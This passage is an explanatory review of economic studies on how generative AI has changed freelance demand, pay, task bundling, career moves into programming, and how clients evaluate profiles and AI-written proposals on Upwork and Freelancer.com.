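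The average project could also be growing because clients no longer pay for small jobs they can do with a chatbot. Chin and colleagues took 36,896 conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts between January 2025 and June 2026 to see whether freelancers were losing the kinds of work that people do with ChatGPT. They used a language model to assign each conversation to one of Upwork's subcategories, based on up to its first five messages. They left out schoolwork and conversations that matched no subcategory.

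For each of 63 subcategories they calculated

AI intensity = ln(share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 / share of Upwork posts in early 2023)

Intensity is positive for work that is more common on ChatGPT than it used to be on Upwork, and negative for work that is less common. If people were simply replacing freelancers with ChatGPT, subcategories with positive intensity should have lost share on Upwork to the others by late 2025.

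Of the 63 subcategories, 43 fit this pattern. If ChatGPT use were unrelated to demand, about half would have fit by chance, so the pattern is probably real, but it has many exceptions. Six subcategories gained share even though people often used ChatGPT for them, and 14 lost share even though people seldom did.

The intensity and the change in share both depend on the 2023 share of Upwork posts, but an error in that share would weaken the pattern rather than create it. If a subcategory happened to have unusually many posts in early 2023, its intensity would come out too low and its share would then tend to fall, which would make it one of the 14 exceptions.

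Personal ChatGPT accounts don't capture all AI use, however. Web development's share fell by almost two percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the largest fall of any subcategory, yet it accounted for under half a percent of the ChatGPT conversations. Businesses that build websites with AI may use a company account or a specialized coding tool instead. But AI use of this kind can't fully explain the fall, because mobile app development, which is also mostly programming, had the largest gain.

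A category's share of posts can also grow without an increase in the number of posts. The share for video and animation grew by about a third between early 2023 and late 2025. If total posts on the platform had fallen by a quarter over the same period, the number of video and animation posts would have stayed about the same (1.33 × 0.75 ≈ 1).

### Why clients buy tasks together

The pay figures suggest that the main change was in the size of projects, which clients decide. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) offers a theory of how employers choose a task bundle, the set of tasks they ask one worker to deliver. In this theory, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so an employer who also gives the expert easy tasks pays expert wages for them. But if the employer splits the tasks among several people, each has to reconstruct what the previous one did. Employers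 choose the bundle that balances the extra pay against the extra work.

For example, a client needs a website that takes ten hours to program and five hours to write. A developer charges $60 an hour for either task, and a writer charges $20. The developer could do the whole project for $900. Hiring both would cost $600 for the programming and $100 for the writing, but the developer would also spend two hours explaining the product and the writer three hours learning about it. That adds $180, for a total of $880.

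| | Developer does everything | Developer and writer |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $900 | $880 |
| AI cuts the writing from five hours to two | $720 | $820 |
| AI halves the cost of the handover | $900 | $790 |

Without AI, the client hires both the developer and the writer. If AI makes writing quicker, the developer gets the whole project and the writer gets nothing, even though the writer can use the same tool. If AI instead produces a clear summary of the product for the writer, splitting the work becomes much cheaper. The second case illustrates Gans's point that AI can change how tasks are divided between jobs without automating any of them, just by making it easier to pass on context. He also warns that an expert's job may survive intact at the expense of a less expert worker who used to do the automated task, as happens to the writer in the first case.

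*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), by Demirer, Horton and colleagues, adds a reason for AI to make jobs narrower. In their model, firms keep tasks together partly because an expensive worker would otherwise sit idle during a handover. If AI takes over the skilled part of a job and leaves only the checking, the worker's time becomes cheaper, so the firm loses less when the worker has to wait. (Horton also sits on the Economic Advisory Council of the Upwork Research Institute.)

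How much this matters for pay depends on how easily a client can split a job into separate tasks. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) point out in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that employers pay for jobs, not single tasks. In a weak bundle, AI can do one task while a person does the rest, so the job shrinks, and demand for workers falls if customers don't buy much more when the product gets cheaper. In a strong bundle, the tasks depend on each other too much to separate, so AI helps the worker do a better job but doesn't replace anyone.

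Adding tasks to an offer protects a freelancer only if the client would be worse off having them done separately. Offering to write 200 product descriptions and upload them to a shop probably gives little protection, because a client can have AI write the text and pay someone only for the uploading. Offering to interview a company's customers and turn what they say into an article gives more, because the writer needs to remember which remark mattered and why.

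### Tasks that clients rarely combined before

In theory, AI could make freelance projects broader or narrower. To find out which, Chin and colleagues counted how many of more than 400 standard tasks, such as "create and produce videos", appeared in each post. AI-related posts contained 3.35 tasks on average, 5 percent more than the 3.19 in other posts. The difference arises because AI-related posts were less likely to contain one or two tasks and more likely to contain three or four. They were no more likely to contain five or more.

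So AI-related projects are only slightly broader, although clients buy 41 percent more hours. Most of the extra hours must therefore go into more work within each task, such as making a longer video or a more complicated chatbot. This agrees with Gans's model, where extra tasks raise a job's hourly wage only if they are harder than its existing tasks.

AI-related posts differed more from other posts in how they combined tasks. The researchers listed every pair of tasks in each post, so a post with four tasks had six pairs. They called a pair uncommon if it had appeared in fewer than 200 posts before generative AI. Uncommon pairs made up 8.4 percent of the pairs in the average AI-related post, compared with 2.4 percent in the average other post. Typical AI-related projects combined AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics, or a chatbot with the programming that connects it to an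 app.

Some of this would have happened even if clients had kept combining tasks exactly as they did before ChatGPT. If one task appears in 2 percent of posts and another in 1 percent, they would appear together by chance in 0.02 percent of posts. If a third task, such as generating video with AI, used to appear in only 0.1 percent of posts, it would have appeared with the first by chance in only 0.002 percent. So when any task that was rare before ChatGPT becomes popular, most of its pairings will be ones that used to be uncommon.

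Chin and colleagues report that in 98.6 percent of the uncommon pairs in AI-related posts, both tasks had each appeared in at least 200 earlier posts. This shows that the tasks were not completely new, but a task could pass that test and still be very rare on a platform of Upwork's size. Their breakdown of the pairs is more informative:

| Pairs in AI-related posts | Share of all pairs | Share that were uncommon before AI |
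|---|---|---|
| Two traditional tasks | 60.1% | 3.4% |
| One AI task and one traditional task | 32.8% | 12.1% |
| Two AI tasks | 7.2% | 15.7% |

In AI-related posts, 3.4 percent of the pairs of traditional tasks were uncommon, slightly more than the 2.4 percent in other posts. Under the study's second definition of an AI task, the 3.4 percent figure falls to 2.2 percent. The comparison is approximate because the breakdown gives more weight to posts with many tasks. Nearly all the novelty therefore comes from clients adding AI tasks to familiar projects. There is little sign that AI has led clients to rearrange the rest of their work, and the study warns against interpreting the results that way.

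The researchers also scored posts by how rare their pairs of tasks had been, this time using only pairs that had appeared in at least 20 earlier posts. They compared posts in the same subcategory and month with similar numbers of tasks. In AI-related posts with two or three tasks, the pairs had been roughly 40 percent less common than those in other posts, and the difference was smaller for larger projects. For generative AI and creative production, the difference was about 60 percent.

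AI-related work as a whole has also become more varied. Chin and colleagues measured this with the effective number of tasks, 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …), where each s is one task's share of the total. Two tasks with equal shares count as 2, but two with shares of 90 and 10 percent count as about 1.2, because one task dominates. For AI-related posts, the effective number rose from 14.6 in early 2023 to 21.2 in late 2025. Video production, social media campaigns and marketing automation gained share, while AI-written content lost it.

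Chin and colleagues suggest that the value of freelance work may increasingly come from connecting such tasks into a finished product. The pay data offer little support for this so far. Creative production has the most unusual combinations of tasks of any AI work on Upwork, but its earnings per contract fell by 13 percent, while earnings rose for AI-augmented professional services, which combine tasks in almost the same way as ordinary projects. Offering a rare combination probably helps only if it is hard for other freelancers to offer, and a video editor can learn to use a video generator fairly quickly.

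### What one freelancer would gain

None of these figures measures an individual freelancer's income over time, which is the hourly rate times the hours per contract times the number of contracts. Upwork's data cover the rate and the hours per contract but not the number of contracts. A freelancer who works 15 hours a week at $40 an hour earns $600. If she switches to AI-related projects and wins as many contracts as before, with the average increase in hours and rate, she earns about $860. A freelancer who is already fully booked at 30 hours a week can't add hours, so only his rate rises, and his weekly income goes from $1,200 to $1,218.

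The first freelancer's gain also depends on winning those contracts. AI posts on Freelancer.com attracted nearly twice as many bids as others, and if the same is true on Upwork, she may spend more unpaid time applying and win fewer projects. But one long contract takes less effort to find than two short ones, and Upwork's average hourly contract reached a record 100 hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS. Longer contracts should help freelancers who have one, though they also mean that a freelancer who misses out loses more paid work.

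Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In its 2025 report, Upwork found that freelancers whose jobs involved at least 25 percent coding earned 11 percent more "for the same jobs" than in November 2022, and took this as evidence that clients were using coders for more advanced work. American consumer prices rose by about 8 percent over that period, so unless Upwork adjusted for inflation, most of the increase only kept up with prices. The figure also leaves out coders who no longer found work on the platform.

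## Freelancers who took up the tools or changed field

When clients began ordering less writing and translation, freelancers in those fields could use AI to work faster, offer other services or leave. Platform records are fairly good evidence of changes of field because they list every job a freelancer bid for. They rarely indicate who used AI, so the effects of adopting the tools are much harder to measure.

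### Moving into programming

Programming was an attractive field to enter because it paid well and ChatGPT could write code for people who had never learned to. On the large platform studied in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), programming jobs paid $345 on average and other jobs $239. The researchers collected 1.6 million job posts from September 2021 to August 2023, set aside image work, and used clients' skill tags to sort the rest into 1,082 small markets. They classed about 85 percent of these markets, including all the programming ones, as exposed to language models and used the others for comparison.

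Relative to the comparison group, job posts fell by 18 percent in programming and 21 percent in other exposed fields, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Bids fell by 21 percent in the other exposed fields but by only 8 percent in programming. As a result, the average programming job attracted 22 percent more bids, compared with 9 percent more in other exposed fields. (These figures convert the study's logarithmic estimates, which the paper reads directly as percentages.)

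Liu and colleagues attribute the extra competition to freelancers who were already on the platform, because newcomers were no more drawn to programming than to other work exposed to AI. Bids held up best for work in scripting languages, which tend to be easier to learn. Bids for work in compiled languages, which usually take more training, fell by 12 percent.

The researchers followed 132,260 freelancers who had bid on jobs both before and after ChatGPT's launch. They measured the share of each job's tags that were for programming, so a job tagged with PHP, JavaScript, copywriting and logo design would count as 50 percent. After the launch, this share rose by about 5 percentage points for the average freelancer.

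Established freelancers moved towards programming the most. Among those with a perfect rating, the programming share rose 7 percentage points more for people from exposed fields than for people from unexposed ones. Among everyone else, the difference was 1.4 points. Freelancers who had never earned anything on the platform did not move towards programming. Liu and colleagues conclude that highly skilled people were better at using ChatGPT to enter a new field. But three quarters of the freelancers had no rating, so the comparison is mostly between people clients had already hired and people they had not.

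Some of the movers were probably programmers already. The researchers counted programming as exposed work, so the average share also rises when a programmer stops bidding for writing jobs on the side. The study can't show how many writers learned to code.

### How the movers fared

Among freelancers with earlier earnings, those from exposed fields who moved towards programming kept their income, while those who did not lost almost a fifth of it. The table shows the study's estimates converted to percentages.

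| Freelancers with earnings before ChatGPT | Monthly earnings | Number of bids | Earnings per bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved towards programming | +7% (not significant) | +5% (not significant) | +13% |
| Did not move | −19% | −14% | −14% |

Liu and colleagues estimate that an active freelancer loses about $1,230 a year by not moving. This is a serious loss for most of the platform's freelancers, because 92% come from developing economies, where average output per person is about $6,800.

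The first row of the table compares movers from exposed fields with movers from unexposed fields, and the second row does the same for stayers. Neither row compares movers with stayers directly, so the 13 percent gain does not mean that movers earned 13 percent more per bid than they would have by staying.

The study also defines movers broadly, as anyone whose programming share rose after ChatGPT, even if only from 30 to 31 percent. Movers account for more than two thirds of the monthly records. Success may also have come before the move, since a freelancer who happened to win a well-paid programming job would have had a good reason to bid for more of them.

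When the researchers included freelancers with no earlier earnings, neither movers nor stayers had a significant change in total earnings. This is partly because earnings that start at zero cannot fall. But it also suggests that moving into programming did little to help the many freelancers who had not yet found a first client.

### Specialists were less likely to move

Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2026) looked beyond programming in *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*. They compared freelancers with more and less AI exposure who were already active on a large platform before ChatGPT. The more exposed freelancers moved away from their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts. Highly skilled freelancers were less likely to change fields, bid for higher-value contracts or cut back on bidding.

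This is because freelancers who change field lose the advantage of their experience. A translator who has spent ten years on patents can charge for knowing the vocabulary and the law, and would give up more by moving into marketing than someone who does simple translations would.

This seems to conflict with the finding that established freelancers moved into programming most, but the two studies measured skill differently. Liu and colleagues used ratings and past earnings per bid. Yiu and colleagues used the skill level a freelancer's earlier jobs required, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. A record of satisfied clients may make it easier to change fields, while freelancers with deep knowledge of one field may have more to lose by leaving it.

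The finding about higher-value contracts is less secure. A May 2025 version of the research, *Strategic Responses to Technological Change*, separated fields where demand fell from fields where more freelancers came to compete. Freelancers changed fields or left the platform when demand fell, but tended to stay in their field and bid for lower-value jobs when competition grew. Knowledge at Wharton likewise reports that freelancers in software and data analysis made a smaller share of their bids on contracts above $1,000. The published article instead groups people by exposure, which may explain the difference, but a result that changes direction with the grouping is poor guidance for a freelancer. Freelancers who bid for higher-value contracts also may not win them.

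According to Knowledge at Wharton, the sample included 312,143 freelancers, and those active before ChatGPT later submitted 51 to 62 percent fewer bids. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, since people chosen for being active in one period tend to be less active in the next.

### Translators lost work and web developers gained it

ChatGPT's effect on freelancers who stayed in their field depended on what that field was. Qiao and colleagues matched translators and web developers with similar freelancers in construction design, which they considered one of the fields ChatGPT affected least. Relative to these designers, translators accepted 9 percent fewer jobs after the launch, and web developers accepted 6 percent more.

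The reported effects on earnings are much larger, a fall of 30 percent for translators and a rise of 66 percent for web developers. As with the estimates by Hui and colleagues, these are not ordinary percentages, because freelancers in the full data had no new job in about four months out of five. If the share of months in which web developers won one typical job had risen by eight percentage points, that alone would produce the 66 percent rise. When the researchers built the comparison group differently, they found a fall of about 15 percent for translators and a rise of about 23 percent for web developers.

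The results also depend on the choice of construction designers as the comparison group. Qiao and colleagues applied the same method to 11 more fields, and 10 of the 13 fields gained work. Photographers had the largest increase in jobs, 24 percent, although ChatGPT could do very little of their work. A bad year for construction designers seems a more likely explanation than ChatGPT. In that case, the study overstates every gain and understates every loss, and the 6 percent gain for web developers may not be real.

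### When better AI stops helping

Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast with their theory that better AI helps freelancers during a honeymoon phase and hurts them after an inflection point. In their model, AI can do a fraction a of the tasks in a job. A job that costs a freelancer c without AI then costs (1 − a)c. The highest price that any client would pay is S(a), which falls as AI improves because more clients can do the work themselves. With n identical freelancers competing, each one's profit works out as

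profit = (S(a) − (1 − a)c)² / (b(n + 1)²)

where b measures how fast the price drops when freelancers offer more work. Better AI raises profit as long as it cuts a freelancer's costs by more than it cuts the top price. The inflection point is where the two cuts are equal, or S′(a) = −c.

If c is $60 and S(a) = 100 − 80a², the gap between top price and cost is $40 without AI. The gap grows to about $51 when AI can do 37.5 percent of the tasks, which raises profit by 64 percent. It then shrinks, returning to $40 at 75 percent. If AI can do all the tasks, the gap is $20 and profit is a quarter of its original level.

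The model has only one turning point because Qiao and colleagues assume that the top price falls slowly at first and then faster. One reason they give is that clients learn from each other how to use AI. But AI could also make a service more valuable, for example if companies want websites with chatbots. The top price might then rise, and the harmful phase would come later or not at all.

The model also holds the number of freelancers fixed, but Liu and colleagues found people moving into programming. If AI widened the gap by 10 percent but the number of competing web developers rose from 10 to 12, each would earn about 13 percent less (1.1² × (11/13)² ≈ 0.87). Better AI can therefore lower freelancers' earnings even before it reaches the inflection point, by making their field easier to enter.

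To test the idea, the researchers estimated the additional effect of GPT-4, a stronger AI system that OpenAI released in March 2023. Writers lost more work, while web developers' jobs barely changed. In information security and financial planning, part of the earlier gain seemed to reverse, though these estimates are not statistically significant by the usual standard. As the researchers' model predicts, no field went from losing work to gaining it. But this is a weak test, because only three fields had lost work to begin with.

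### Has web development passed the inflection point?

The published version of the study, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), still presents web development as a field that gained from ChatGPT. But the preprint's data end in October 2023, and coding tools have improved greatly since then.

Other evidence suggests that the early gains from AI may be over. Liu and colleagues found falling demand for programming as early as 2023. The recent drop in web development's share of job posts on Upwork also suggests this, although AI coding tools cannot fully explain the drop.

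A smaller share of posts doesn't necessarily mean lower earnings, because clients may be ordering fewer but larger websites. In the model, once an occupation passes the inflection point, each improvement in AI reduces both the number of jobs and freelancers' profits. Checking this would require data on web developers' earnings before and after the main AI model releases of 2024 to 2026. The evidence so far makes it plausible, but not certain, that web development has passed that point.

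### Danish employees who use chatbots

None of these platform studies could observe who used AI. Qiao and colleagues came slightly closer by comparing freelancers by location. Web developers in the United States gained about 16 percent more jobs, compared with about 6 percent for those elsewhere. The researchers suggest this is because Americans had better access to ChatGPT, but American freelancers also differ in other ways, such as the clients they know.

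A large study of employees did record who used AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, software developers and marketers. They linked the answers to official records of each person's monthly pay and hours from before ChatGPT's launch to December 2024.

Since ChatGPT came out, chatbot users' earnings have grown no faster than those of similar non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Users did earn more than non-users, by about 9 percent if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4 percent if it did not, but both gaps existed before ChatGPT. Without the earlier pay records, a researcher could easily have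 mistaken these gaps for an effect of chatbots.

Workers' tasks changed more than their pay. Among chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote the tools, about 8 percent had taken on new tasks because of them. Where employers did promote them, the figure was about 17 percent. Roughly a third of the new AI-related work was checking output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and a quarter was fitting chatbots into the workplace. Some of the new work went to people who had never used a chatbot, such as teachers who had to detect homework written by AI. Workers with new AI-related tasks had no extra growth in earnings either.

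Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Earnings for users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than for all other employed Danish workers, and Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may help people enter better-paid work. But people often change jobs because they have a better offer, and the comparison group was not limited to non-users who had also changed occupation. Changing jobs may also have led people to use chatbots, which may be especially useful in an unfamiliar job.

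The lack of a pay effect may not apply to freelancers. When an employee finishes early, the employer usually gets the extra time, and 85 percent of chatbot users in the survey spent some of the time they saved on other work tasks. A freelancer on a fixed price can sell that time to someone else if there is demand for it. The study also compares users with non-users, so it could miss an effect that raised or lowered everyone's pay equally. Humlum and Vestergaard consider this unlikely, partly because almost no non-users said chatbots had affected their earnings.

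### The experiment that is missing

It is still unknown how much freelancers' incomes rise when they adopt AI or start selling AI services. Studies that follow individual freelancers before and after these changes are hard to find. The pay gap for AI projects on Upwork does not measure the effect, because it compares different projects and different people.

Liu and colleagues propose giving a random sample of freelancers access to particular AI tools and tracking how their bidding changes. Anyone can now use a free chatbot, so such an experiment would probably have to offer training or a paid subscription, and some freelancers would use AI whether or not they received the offer. Suppose 70 percent of the freelancers who receive the offer become regular users, compared with 40 percent of the others, and the first group earns $60 a month more on average. The offer would then have changed the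 behaviour of 30 percent of the group, and those freelancers would have gained about $200 a month each (60 / 0.30). The researchers would have to count all income, including from work outside the platform, and include freelancers who quit.

Even this experiment could mislead if the freelancers compete for the same jobs. For example, if everyone starts with ten jobs a month, and training half of them lets each take two jobs from the other half, the trained freelancers end up with 12 jobs each and the untrained with eight. The gap is four jobs, although each trained freelancer gained only two and the total did not change. To detect this, researchers could train a tenth of the freelancers in some fields and most of them in others, then compare how the untrained fare in the two groups of fields.

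### When users also expect to lose work

In mid-2025, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. Twenty-one of them used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups.

One participant who worked in digital marketing said that Gemini and ChatGPT made him more productive. A graphic designer said that AI took 15 minutes at most to make a logo that used to take three to five days, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result. Another participant had left graphic design for academic writing because simple design work no longer paid. Freelancers he knew used to have an unwritten rule against selling a logo for less than $5, but some now charged $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then design templates and AI.

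A designer who charges $2 for a logo instead of $5 has to sell two and a half times as many to earn the same amount. As with the writers who all adopt AI, designers can all do this only if clients want that many more logos.

Clients can also bargain down a freelancer's price by saying they could use AI instead, whether or not they could really do the job. A freelancer who does search engine optimization and social media marketing told Hasan that clients sometimes say "I can do this with AI, too" when they offer her less.

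Freelancers take up AI to avoid falling behind, but prices fall when competitors and clients use it too, which Hasan calls an adoption bind. Eleven of the 16 who said AI was replacing work thought it mainly threatened someone else, such as beginners or people in other fields. One web developer said AI had been very bad for graphic design and content writing, but web work was still in high demand.

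The interviews illustrate how individual freelancers can gain while the market as a whole loses, but not how often this happens. Twenty-five of the participants were students, and Hasan found them through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups. Only three directly described pressure on prices, and none said their own use of AI had lowered what they charged.

### Does correcting AI output wear down skills?

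Freelancers who keep their clients may still do different work. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that this can erode their skills. Clients produce a first draft with AI, then hire a freelancer to correct it for less than they used to pay for original work. Because freelancers learn mostly through paid projects, a writer who mainly corrects AI drafts gets less practice at writing. If AI later becomes able to correct its own work, that writer loses the correction work too and is left with weaker writing skills.

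Translation is the main precedent. Even before ChatGPT, many translators had moved from writing translations to correcting machine drafts, known as post-editing. Agencies set lower rates for this than for translation from scratch, although correcting a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning can be harder than translating it anew. Rajpal sees the same change in software, where developers increasingly review code that an AI tool wrote. Freelancers usually lack the colleagues and company training that employees can still learn from.

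Rajpal's article is a position paper that draws on other research and on interviews from an unfinished study. It does not measure anyone's skills. Its argument also depends on the remaining work giving people little chance to learn, which is not always true. One of Hasan's participants said that clients often build 60 to 70 percent of a software project with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it. That developer spends more time on difficult problems than before, much like the accounting clerks whose simple tasks computers took over.

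Beginners have more reason to worry, because they used to learn on the simple jobs that clients now do with AI. The developer who described unfinished projects also said that junior positions at software companies had disappeared. If he is right, experienced freelancers could stay skilled while fewer new ones reach their level. To test this, researchers would need to measure how well people work without AI before and after a long period of correcting its output.

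Keeping their skills current also takes freelancers time that clients don't pay for. Ten of Hasan's 30 participants said AI was forcing them to change or update their skills. A freelancer who works 30 paid hours a week at $20 an hour and spends another five hours learning new tools earns about $17 an hour overall.

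## How clients choose between freelancers since ChatGPT

Learning a tool or changing field pays off only if clients can tell who is good at the work and will pay more for it. AI could weaken both conditions. If a beginner with a chatbot can nearly match an expert, clients have less reason to pay for expertise and may choose by price (commoditization). Clients also learn less from reading applications if a chatbot can write a convincing one for anybody.

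### Predicting who wins contracts on Upwork

Siddiq and Zhang (2026) looked for commoditization on Upwork in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*. In March 2026 they collected all the platform's searchable profiles, then kept those of the 49,610 freelancers who had started a contract in 2022 and listed a field of work. These freelancers won 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026, though in an average quarter more than half of them won none.

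The researchers sorted the information a client can see into four kinds. Self-presentation covers a freelancer's title, description, skill tags and country. Credentials are education, past jobs and portfolio. Reputation consists of earlier contracts on Upwork, clients' ratings and comments, and badges such as "Top Rated". Price is the hourly rate on the profile. Economists describe the first three as signals of human capital, the knowledge and experience that make someone productive.

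A language model converted the text into numbers that reflect its meaning, as in the study by Teutloff and colleagues. For each quarter, Siddiq and Zhang fitted an equation that predicts a freelancer's contracts from these numbers, the ratings and badges, and the hourly rate. The equation used for each freelancer was always fitted to other freelancers. The predictions accounted for about a third of the variation in demand.

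They then divided each prediction among the four kinds of information using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. A simplified, hypothetical example has only two kinds of information, profile and price, and a platform where the average freelancer wins 2 contracts. The equation predicts that an editor will win 3 contracts based on her profile alone, 2.4 based on her price alone and 3.2 based on both. Her profile adds 1 contract if it enters the equation first and 0.8 if it enters after the price, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.9. Her price adds 0.4 if it enters first and 0.2 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values add up to 1.2, the gap between the 3.2 contracts predicted for her and the average of 2.

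With four kinds of information there are 16 possible combinations, and the researchers fitted an equation for each one. The result for every freelancer in every quarter is

prediction = average + self-presentation + credentials + reputation + price

where each term after the average is a Shapley value and can be positive or negative.

Finally, Siddiq and Zhang used difference-in-differences to compare how these values changed after ChatGPT's launch in fields with more and less AI exposure. They measure a field's exposure as the share of its tasks that people could do in half the time or less with a language model alone. Translation scores highest at 0.80, accounting scores 0.20, and audio production scores zero.

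### What changed in the most exposed fields

The table compares the most exposed fields with unexposed ones. The figures for single signals in the last column come from converting the study's logarithmic estimates.

| Change relative to unexposed fields | Whole period since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of self-presentation | −2.8% | −3.9% |
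| Contribution of credentials | −2.4% | −3.2% |
| Contribution of reputation | −2.9% | −3.5% |
| All three human capital signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

The estimated fall in contracts agrees with earlier estimates of falling demand for exposed work, but probably understates the decline. The researchers added one to each freelancer's contract count before taking logarithms, because zero has no logarithm. A drop from 2 contracts to 1.79 therefore counts as a 7 percent loss (from 3 to 2.79), although the actual loss is more than 10 percent.

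The 7.8 percent figure means that the information in an exposed freelancer's profile now adds less to her predicted demand, by an amount equal to about 7.8 percent of that demand. It does not mean that clients give profiles 7.8 percent less attention. Some fall was inevitable because the four contributions have to add up to the prediction, so when contracts fall by 7 percent, the contributions must fall by about as much in total. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this, but they find it informative that the fall is spread almost evenly over the three human capital signals while price moves in the opposite direction.

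But this split could also arise without any change in how clients choose. The equation has no separate term for a freelancer's field, but titles, job histories and past contracts all indicate it. When the researchers matched each freelancer with the one whose self-presentation was most similar, the two worked in the same broad category 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent for random pairs. If clients picked among translators exactly as before but ordered 10 percent less translation, a translator's profile would predict less work, and the measured contribution of all three signals would fall for every translator, good or bad. An hourly rate indicates much less about the field, so its measured contribution would fall little.

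The price result has a related weakness, because each quarter's equation applies the same price effect to every field. If clients across Upwork began to favour cheaper freelancers, price would contribute more in fields with low rates, even if clients buying translation had changed no more than clients buying photography. A more flexible model, which can let the effect of price vary by field, gave similar figures, so this may not be the whole explanation. The contribution of price was also shifting before ChatGPT, by about a seventh as much as afterwards.

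### Are freelancers becoming interchangeable?

Siddiq and Zhang also ran two tests that address commoditization more directly. In the first, they split freelancers into halves by how much their human capital signals had added to their predicted demand before ChatGPT. The half with stronger signals won more contracts throughout. After the launch, its lead shrank by 6.2 percent more in the most exposed fields than in unexposed ones. In the last four quarters, the difference was 10.3 percent.

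The second test split freelancers by hourly rate. Before ChatGPT, those with higher rates won more contracts, perhaps because clients took a high price as a sign of quality. After ChatGPT, the lead of expensive freelancers in exposed fields shrank by 3.2 percent relative to unexposed fields, which is not statistically significant, and by a statistically significant 7.9 percent in the last four quarters. It should have grown if clients had come to rely more on price as a sign of quality. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* reports the 7.9 percent as an increase in contracts won by cheaper freelancers, but they did not necessarily win more, because the lead can also shrink when both groups lose work.

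The first test is less convincing because, again, the measure adds one to each contract count. If a strong freelancer drops from 5 contracts to 4 and a weak one from an average of 1 to 0.8, both lose a fifth of their work, and clients' preferences haven't changed. But the measure compares 6 with 5 and 2 with 1.8, so the strong freelancer's lead appears to shrink by about 7 percent. A uniform fall in demand for exposed work could therefore produce much of the 10.3 percent. This problem affects the price test less because the two price groups started much closer together.

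Chance is harder to rule out than the number of freelancers suggests, because exposure varies only between 102 fields. To check, Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among the fields 2,000 times. For the last four quarters, the shuffled scores produced a change at least as large as the real one in 17 percent of shuffles for the strong freelancers' lead and 12 percent for the expensive freelancers' lead. Both leads shrank by at least the real amount in only 0.5 percent of shuffles, which they regard as stronger support. However, a low joint figure is to be expected even from two weak results, since two unrelated results that each turn up in one shuffle out of ten will turn up together in only one out of a hundred.

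The study also records most profile details only as they were in March 2026. That matters little for hourly rates, which closely match what the same freelancers earned before ChatGPT, but some people will have rewritten their descriptions. It also excludes anyone who closed their account before then. If experienced translators were more likely to leave, as they seemed to be in the study by Qiao and colleagues, the figures understate what strong freelancers lost.

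Some of the exposure scores are also questionable now. Graphic design has a score of zero and full-stack web development 0.05, because the scores predate good image generators and coding agents. These fields are the comparison group, so if AI has made designers and programmers more interchangeable too, the study would underestimate how much it has done so for translators and writers.

Clients seem to have moved towards cheaper freelancers for work exposed to AI since 2025, but the evidence is recent and fairly weak. Data from another platform, Freelancer.com, show no such move in earlier years. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that, for coding jobs there, a lower bid improved a freelancer's chances of being hired by almost the same amount in mid-2024 as before ChatGPT.

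### Applications that a chatbot can write

Applications on Freelancer.com consist of a price bid and a short written proposal. On April 19, 2023, the platform introduced the AI Bid Writer, a button that writes a proposal from the job post and the freelancer's profile. Only freelancers on the Plus plan ($8.95 a month) or a more expensive one could use it, and clients could not see who had. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the tool's effects using 5.8 million applications submitted from January to September 2023 for jobs in internet marketing and PHP, a programming language for websites.

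Each proposal received a tailoring score from 0 to 1, based on how many distinctive words it shared with the job post. Before the tool was introduced, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher was 17 percent more likely to win the job. Pasting the same text into every application takes little effort, so a tailored proposal was a sign that the freelancer had read the post and wanted the work.

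Nearly two thirds of freelancers with access tried the tool, and it produced 17 percent of all proposals after the launch. Cui and colleagues measured its effect by comparing freelancers with and without access before and after April 2023. Using the tool raised a proposal's tailoring score by 1.31 standard deviations. Freelancers who used to write generic proposals improved the most.

The benefit to freelancers is less certain. Access to the tool raised the chance that a client would start a private chat by 0.38 percentage points, from a baseline of 7.4 percent. This estimated effect disappears if the two groups would have diverged even slightly without the tool. The researchers also had to assume that the effect of GPT-4, released only a month earlier, had settled by then.

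Tailoring became much less useful. Its association with getting a chat fell by 52 percent, and its association with getting the job disappeared. Clients discounted AI-written proposals most, perhaps because they recognized some of them, but tailoring also lost 36 percent of its value in proposals written without the AI writing button. Freelancers who still wrote by hand therefore lost part of the reward for tailoring, although some proposals written without the button may have come from ChatGPT, which the platform could not detect. Clients who had hired someone in the previous three months reacted more strongly than newcomers.

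Galdin and Silbert followed the same platform for longer, from January 2021 to July 2024. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and had a language model grade proposals on nine questions, such as whether the freelancer understood the goal of the task. Questions about whether the proposal was tailored to the job counted double, and a proposal nearly identical to another by the same freelancer got no points on those questions.

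Before ChatGPT, when the average bid was $149, a proposal one standard deviation better improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same difference in quality was worth $14.85, a fall of 42 percent. Tailoring still had some value, then, a year after Cui and colleagues found it had none for winning jobs. The studies measured tailoring differently, and a grade for understanding the task may capture things that a count of shared words misses.

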